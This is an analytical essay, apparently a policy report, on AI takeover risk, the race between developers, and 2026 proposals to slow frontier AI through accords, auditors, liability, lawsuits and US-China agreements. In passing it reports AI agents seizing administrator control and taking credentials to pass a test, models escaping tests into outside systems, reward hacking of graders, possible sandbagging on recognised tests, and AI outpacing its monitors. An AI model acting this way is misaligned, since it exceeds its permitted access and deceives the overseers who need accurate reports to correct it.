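The AI Futures Project's two estimates come closest to comparing a race with a common rule. The project put the chance of a takeover at 75 per cent, and thought a "safety-case" regime could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Both estimates cover the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, which the project assumed would last 18 months at full speed. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) explains that under a safety-case regime, a company has to convince outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. If they aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

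The project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. It calculated that, with three leading companies, a total risk of 40 per cent would allow each company a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. That monthly figure is correct if the period still lasts 18 months. At full speed, the same arithmetic gives about 2.5 per cent a month. But the regime would slow development, and if the period stretched to 30 months, each company would have to average less than 0.6 per cent a month to keep the total at 40 per cent.

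The gap of 35 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of the race. Part of it could come from changes that have little to do with speed, since the regime would encourage companies to use safer but more expensive designs and to give someone the authority to withdraw a dangerous model. The gap also leaves out the race with China, because the rules would bind only American companies. Greenblatt's estimate of 7 per cent, which assumes the most political will, suggests that a broader effort could reduce the risk much further. But this figure isn't an estimate of the risk without a race either, since political will could improve safety in many other ways.

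The 40 per cent figure also assumes that auditors would stop dangerous models. Westover doubts that they would. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. If the regime had only an even chance of working as the project assumed, and otherwise achieved nothing, the expected risk would be 57.5 per cent and the reduction in risk would fall from 35 percentage points to 17.5.

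The condition about China seems easier to meet. The project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China.

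### Comparing a race with a common rule

Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Many people in the industry think competition limits those choices. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their statement is good evidence that the pressure exists, but it doesn't establish how much danger the pressure adds.

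To find out how much the race contributes to the risk of losing control, we would need to compare the risk in two worlds with the same technology, researchers and difficulty of alignment. Developers would race in one world, while a common rule would bind them all in the other.

Suppose racing gives researchers two years to solve alignment, while a common rule gives them five. The chance of losing control is 5 per cent even if they solve it in time, and 85 per cent if they don't. The table uses these and other invented numbers.

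| How hard alignment is | Solved within two years | Solved within five years | Risk if developers race | Risk under a common rule | Race's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 100% | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| Hard, but more time helps | 20% | 70% | 69% | 29% | 40 points |
| Extremely hard | 0% | 5% | 85% | 81% | 4 points |

The race's contribution is 80 points (85 minus 5) multiplied by the increase in the chance of success from the extra time. The race matters most when alignment is neither easy nor extremely hard, because researchers will probably solve an easy problem even during a race, and three more years will rarely make a difference to an extremely hard one.

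A high risk of losing control therefore doesn't show that the race is to blame. Someone who thinks all three cases are equally likely would put the risk at 54 per cent with a race and 38 per cent with a common rule, so the race would contribute 16 points. A pessimist who gives the easy case a 10 per cent chance, the middle case 20 and the extremely hard case 70 would put the risk with a race at 74 per cent, but the race would contribute only 11 points. The starting risk also matters in Gan's model, where the same shift of computing power to safety removes 24 points from a risk of 75 per cent but only 11 from a risk of 25 per cent.

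The benefit of delay also depends on how long it lasts. If 20 years would give researchers an even chance of success in the extremely hard case, a rule that lasted that long would reduce the risk to 45 per cent, and the race would contribute 40 points instead of 4. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that allowing companies to use only 15 per cent of their computing power to develop more capable AI from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think would probably not be enough to prevent a takeover. A rule that forbade dangerous AI until researchers had solved alignment would prevent most of the risk for as long as everyone obeyed it, however hard the problem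 was.

Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* suggests that AI of roughly human ability might well learn to do what its supervisor intends if training offers few chances to succeed by deceiving or overpowering the supervisor. But OpenAI's training rewarded agents for getting around their limits, so current methods don't reliably meet that condition.

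EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* describes a competition between AI's ability to evade monitors and its usefulness in building better ones. If oversight falls behind, people lose the tools they relied on to keep up and may never regain control. Even a short delay could therefore be very valuable before oversight falls behind, but nearly worthless afterwards.

### Which sceptical arguments have the results of 2026 weakened?

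The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that AI is unlikely to keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, because good ideas become harder to find and any part of research that AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. Rendall and colleagues count this among the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion.

The disagreement is partly about which grows faster, the speed of research or its difficulty. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If the next generation takes 1.5 times as much work to develop as the last, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much work, it will take 50% longer to arrive and progress will slow down.

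The evidence so far favours acceleration. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the combined score of the company's models on a range of tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power for training couldn't explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and the public version of the report leaves out key evidence. These results weaken the argument that bottlenecks would stop AI from speeding up its own development, but one near-doubling doesn't show that the acceleration will last.

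Slower self-improvement wouldn't make AI safe. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI doesn't improve its own software and computing power stops growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* relies on a different kind of delay. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* replies that AGI could do much of the adoption work itself, including connecting to a company's systems and planning staff training. It accepts, however, that regulation is a very strong reason to expect delay.

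AI companies have been quick to adopt AI in their own work, as Anthropic's handover of research work to Claude shows. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that hospitals and power stations will adopt it slowly, but loss of control could begin at an AI company long before they do.

They also expect owners to withdraw misbehaving AI before trusting it with anything important. The record is mixed. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after worrying test results, as they would predict. But earlier in the year, it had discovered that agents had taken control of a shared system, and two days later it resumed the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

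Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence for misaligned, power-seeking AI in 2023 and found it concerning but inconclusive. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people set them, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. The Hugging Face attack now provides a limited example, since the agents gained administrator-level control and took credentials to pass a test. It doesn't show AI trying to gain lasting power over people, so Hadshar's caution about the most extreme outcomes still seems right. But tests that find no such behavior are less reassuring than they were in 2023, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues.

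Other sceptics' doubts don't depend on AI progress being slow. Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that there was an 80 to 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within 20 years, but that rogue AI wasn't the main concern. Faster progress does little to refute this view, but evidence about how very capable AI behaves would test it much more directly.

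### What shorter timelines change

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think 2027 will probably see the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development very much.

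METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that progress at the company is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. The methods draw heavily on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

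The forecasters' record is another reason for caution, because their forecasts have changed quickly and could change again in either direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65 per cent as fast as their scenario *AI 2027* predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, they concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

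If the new forecasts are right, any risk estimate with a deadline should rise. For example, Carlsmith's original 5 per cent would rise to about 10 per cent if we treated his first two premises, about possibility and incentives, as certain, even with no change of view about alignment. This doesn't apply to the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent, which already assumes that the technology arrives.

Faster progress could also leave less time for safety research. Suppose, in the middle case of the invented example, that a race gave researchers one year instead of two, and their chance of solving alignment fell from 20 to 10 per cent. The risk with a race would rise from 69 to 77 per cent. If a common rule still gave them five years, the race would add 48 percentage points to the risk instead of 40.

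But countries and companies need time to agree on a rule. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate an international agreement afterwards, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If such AI is a year away and an agreement takes two years, the agreement will come too late unless something slows development.

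## What could change the incentives?

Developers would have more reason to slow down if they lost less by being cautious or more by going ahead. People have proposed limits that bind every developer at once, laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause, outside checks on progress that companies now keep hidden, and agreements between states. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly took up several of these ideas within a few weeks.

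### Autumn 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down. His reasons, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei had seen little point in the calls for a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

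He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

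About an hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon after noon. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

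The White House was much less receptive. On 13 September, President Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). David Sacks, who had led the administration's AI policy, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was just a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

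On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that it asks of companies building frontier models:

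1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

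The Accord mentions that governments might later turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

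On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law to regulate frontier AI, and Altman and Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic criticised the measure that OpenAI wanted to use for those limits. Meanwhile, Trump's AI task force met the companies that had signed the Accord and set a deadline for them to appoint outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies have until 31 December, and standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

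### Limits that bind every developer

A limit shared by all AI companies makes caution less of a disadvantage, because a company that obeys it doesn't lose its place to a rival that carries on. But companies may be unable to set such a limit themselves. If three airlines agreed to run fewer flights, competition authorities would probably treat them as a cartel, and a deal between AI companies to hold back better products could look much the same to them. Amodei therefore asked the US government for an antitrust waiver.

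The law he outlined in November would avoid this problem by making the limits compulsory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers including loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
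- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The last two go well beyond what Amodei wanted a few months earlier. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing and a government power to block releases, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. He also warned against regulating ahead of the dangers that were actually emerging.

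One possible way to slow AI development is a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The wait may delay Anthropic very little, because it can keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, two weeks without it delays progress by just over two days. If it makes research twice as fast, the delay is a week. The rule therefore slows a company more when AI is improving itself faster, but never by more than two weeks per model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, presents it as a small first step.

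Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei considers that a long time because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay partly answers Sacks's dare, but Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 that same month, so it had a new model to sell while it waited.

Compulsory limits also give the government a power it could misuse, for example by blocking a harmless model from a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions, and his June proposal would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A company could then challenge a decision in court, but the conflicting rulings in Anthropic's own dispute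 show how slow and uncertain that can be.

### OpenAI's capability limits

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a proposal by Altman and Brockman to limit what AI can do instead of how quickly it improves. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

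Such limits need a measure of ability that companies can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if ten words were equally likely. Lower scores mean better predictions. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's answers.

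Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with other companies on measurement. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for the results of its actions.

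The objection about reinforcement learning is especially serious. A company could stop improving its model's predictions once it reached the perplexity limit, then use rewards to train the same model to plan, write software and work for weeks without help. The model would become much more capable, while its perplexity might hardly change. The experiments on o3 and OpenAI's own training records suggest that this kind of training can also teach models to break rules to get better scores from their graders. A perplexity limit could therefore encourage companies to rely on the kind of training most closely linked to the problem the limit was meant to contain.

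Perplexity could still serve as one measure among several. Adding tests of hacking, AI research and long tasks would make the limit harder to evade, though a model might deliberately do badly on those tests if it recognised them. OpenAI's proposal would also need an agreed way to judge whether safeguards were adequate, which auditors don't yet have.

### A ban on superintelligence

Some people want to stop companies from building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which Berkowitz describes as the more extreme alternative to the companies' plans.

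A ban on superintelligence would change the incentives more than a limit on the pace of development, because nobody could expect to gain from building it first. But a ban would be hard to define, because whether a system is superintelligent depends on what it can do, and its developers may not know that until they have built it. A law would need to apply earlier, for example by limiting the computing power that a company could use to train or run a model, as Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human*. Any such limit would probably block some harmless systems and allow some dangerous ones.

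Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable". His objections are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. The first objection is much weaker if the ban covers those states too. The others depend on how soon researchers could learn to control superintelligence. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

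### Would limits protect the leading companies?

Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of everyone. Compliance costs can favour large companies. If testing cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Amodei's June proposal reduces this problem by covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A start-up that could afford to train such a model could probably afford to test it.

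The effect of capability limits depends a lot on how the government writes them. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some agreed scale and its rival's best model scores 80. The table compares two rules for the following year.

| Rule (invented numbers) | Leader can reach | Rival can reach | Leader's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model may score above 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
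| Each company may improve its score by 10 per cent | 110 | 88 | 22 |

A ceiling lets the rival catch up, while a limit on each company's rate of improvement protects the leader. OpenAI's proposal resembles a ceiling. Amodei's proposal for the whole industry could become either, so Karpf has good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to settle the details. That concern is about who writes the limit and how, and it gives little reason to have no limit.

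### Could Congress pass a limit?

The US has no federal law that limits how fast companies may develop AI. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's November proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their Senate leader's office says AI will be a top priority.

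They would still need Trump's signature or the votes of two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Stanton interviewed two professors who disagree about the prospects. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any regulation and thinks a bipartisan approach is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

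The two sides also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as a costly compliance burden. The administration's proposed legislation would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones could leave developers with fewer restraints than they have now.

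### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law reduces the externality by making a company compensate the people it injures. But under ordinary negligence rules, victims must prove the company was careless, which is difficult when even the developer can't explain why its model did something. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, with lighter rules for other systems. This would give companies a commercial reason to sell narrower or more closely supervised tools, which would be cheaper to insure. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already use existing law much more aggressively to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

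Some liability rules are already changing. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving negligence. It is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. In the US, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would let people sue over defective AI systems in a similar way. Stanton reports that AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled.

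Ordinary liability is poorly suited to the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns, and if a disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to sue. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the risk the company took.

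Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, and one in 10,000 escapes of this kind would cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. Ordinary compensation would be $10 million, but the expected cost of the catastrophe is $500 million per escape. A company that had to pay that extra amount after each escape would bear the cost of the catastrophic risk while it could still pay.

It would be hard to know that the chance is one in 10,000, because two expert witnesses could easily differ by a factor of 100 and a dangerous fault might cause no small accidents beforehand. American courts would also struggle to award so much. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 50 times. Liability therefore seems much better suited to frequent, traceable failures than to a sudden and permanent loss of control.

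### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

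If the plaintiffs won, the court would in effect impose a common limit on five rivals without waiting for Congress. But a judge would have to decide how dangerous future models will be, using predictions that experts dispute, and stop an industry worth trillions of dollars. Other American companies and foreign developers could carry on unless someone restrained them too.

The case could also make companies less willing to admit risks. If a chief executive's warnings become evidence against the company, its lawyers will advise silence, and the public will learn less about the risks. Companies that sell shares would still have to tell investors about serious risks. Basu notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

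### Checks that reveal hidden progress

A limit does little good if a company can break it in secret, and a company that keeps its promises has no way to prove it to rivals who can't see inside. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They would work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. They would report incidents, check whether the company followed its own safety rules, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators.

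Checks done only before a release come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Amodei's law would therefore require a risk assessment before a company started training a frontier model or using it internally.

Requiring companies to report incidents would also make honest companies less likely to look worse than secretive ones. When reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses four incidents can look more dangerous than one that had ten and disclosed none. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about their safety practices.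 Cohen expects more disclosure of errors to affect how companies behave and increase public demand for regulation.

The federal government's checks are partly secret. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI, but the administration had not published it by September. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. A government has good reason to hide the details of a model's hacking abilities, but a review can't reassure rivals and the public if they haven't seen its rules.

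### Can companies police themselves?

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators will restrain anyone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who works beside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and may hesitate to offend a future employer. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud.

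There is considerable evidence for his view so far. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had agreed not to assess how OpenAI handled it. An internal team can also find a problem without having the power to make anyone fix it. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the Accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

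The Accord's outside auditors face a similar difficulty. Each company will hire its own auditor and can usually replace one that is too strict. The auditors are also due to be in place before the standards for the controls they will check. The Accord does require an independent committee of the board to hear from them, so they won't report only to the managers they are auditing. This is useful, but directors answer to shareholders, who may gain from a fast release.

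Voluntary checks still have some value. Someone with inside access can find and publish important facts even without the power to stop anything, as METR did when it studied Anthropic.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and in November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk. The two largely agree on this point. A law could address much of Karpf's objection by having a regulator choose the evaluators and pay them competitive salaries, funded by a fee on all developers. Evaluators would then lose little by criticising a company, and the company couldn't send them away.

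### How much time does the American lead allow?

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise China would overtake them.

The size of the lead limits how long companies can delay their progress without falling behind, however slightly they slow down. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. If they work at half their rivals' speed, the lead lasts a year, in which they make six months' worth of progress. If they work at four-fifths of their rivals' speed, it lasts two and a half years, in which they make two years' worth. The total delay is six months in both cases.

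Even if China needed a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the United States could slow down by at most a year without losing its lead, which is the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. But a slowdown within that lead doesn't require trusting China, so the difficulty of verifying Chinese compliance is no reason to reject it.

Export controls could extend American companies' lead over Chinese developers. Amodei wants the US to block sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power in foreign data centres, stealing American models, or training their own systems on those models' outputs. If these measures slowed Chinese progress by a fifth, American companies could slow down by as much without losing any of their lead.

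The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. If the US slowed down but kept its chip controls, Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as a way for the US to stay ahead, and respond by spending more on their own chips. The US could instead offer to relax some controls in return for limits it could verify, and restore the controls if China cheated, which would give China something to lose by breaking the agreement. Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation on safety, which leaves the US with less to offer.

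### Agreements between states

The US and China have taken a modest step towards cooperation. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House moved to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese data centre and shut down American hospitals, the US government might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick warning from Beijing could prevent retaliation and help American engineers stop the agents.

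A hotline doesn't make racing less attractive, and a government could use it to lie. In a crisis, the US might not believe that an attack was an accident. But the two governments could use the hotline for minor incidents and learn how far to trust each other's reports. That matters if each would be careful as long as it expected the other to be careful too.

A treaty limiting AI would need much stronger checks. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a treaty might start by limiting computing power. Enforcing it wouldn't require finding every hidden chip. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips three months, a secret site with 5,000 chips would need five years, and spies or whistleblowers would have a good chance of exposing it in that time.

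That protection weakens as AI research advances. If better methods cut the required computing power to a tenth, the secret site could finish in six months. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, or the treaty would have to restrict research into more efficient training, and research is much easier to hide than a data centre. The claim that nobody can verify compliance abroad is therefore too strong for the next few years, but it could become true if governments wait too long or treat an agreement as permanent.

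The United States and China each need to be able to verify that the other is showing restraint. Chinese officials can't see whether Anthropic or OpenAI has slowed down, and they have little reason to trust a voluntary American accord with no penalties. Embedded evaluators and compulsory reporting at American companies could make US restraint more credible to China, especially if Chinese experts could examine some of the results without learning how to build the models.

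Berkowitz observes that nobody in China is similarly reconsidering how fast to develop AI. This is less discouraging than it sounds because there is no clear public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and a government that isn't trying to build superintelligence gives up less by agreeing not to. China's leaders would still want assurance that the US wasn't using a treaty to hold back the rest of their country's AI industry.

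The most ambitious plans combine national limits with an international agreement. Greenblatt's Plan A, the source of the 7 per cent estimate for the risk of an AI takeover, assumes a strong agreement that removes most of the pressure to race and allows perhaps ten years of slower development, with heavy spending on safety and security. The AI Futures Project uses the same label for its *AI 2040: Plan A*. The American lead is far too short to allow a ten-year slowdown without China's participation. The two governments have agreed on narrow points, such as the hotline and the 2024 promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but neither agreement restricts the AI that either country may build.
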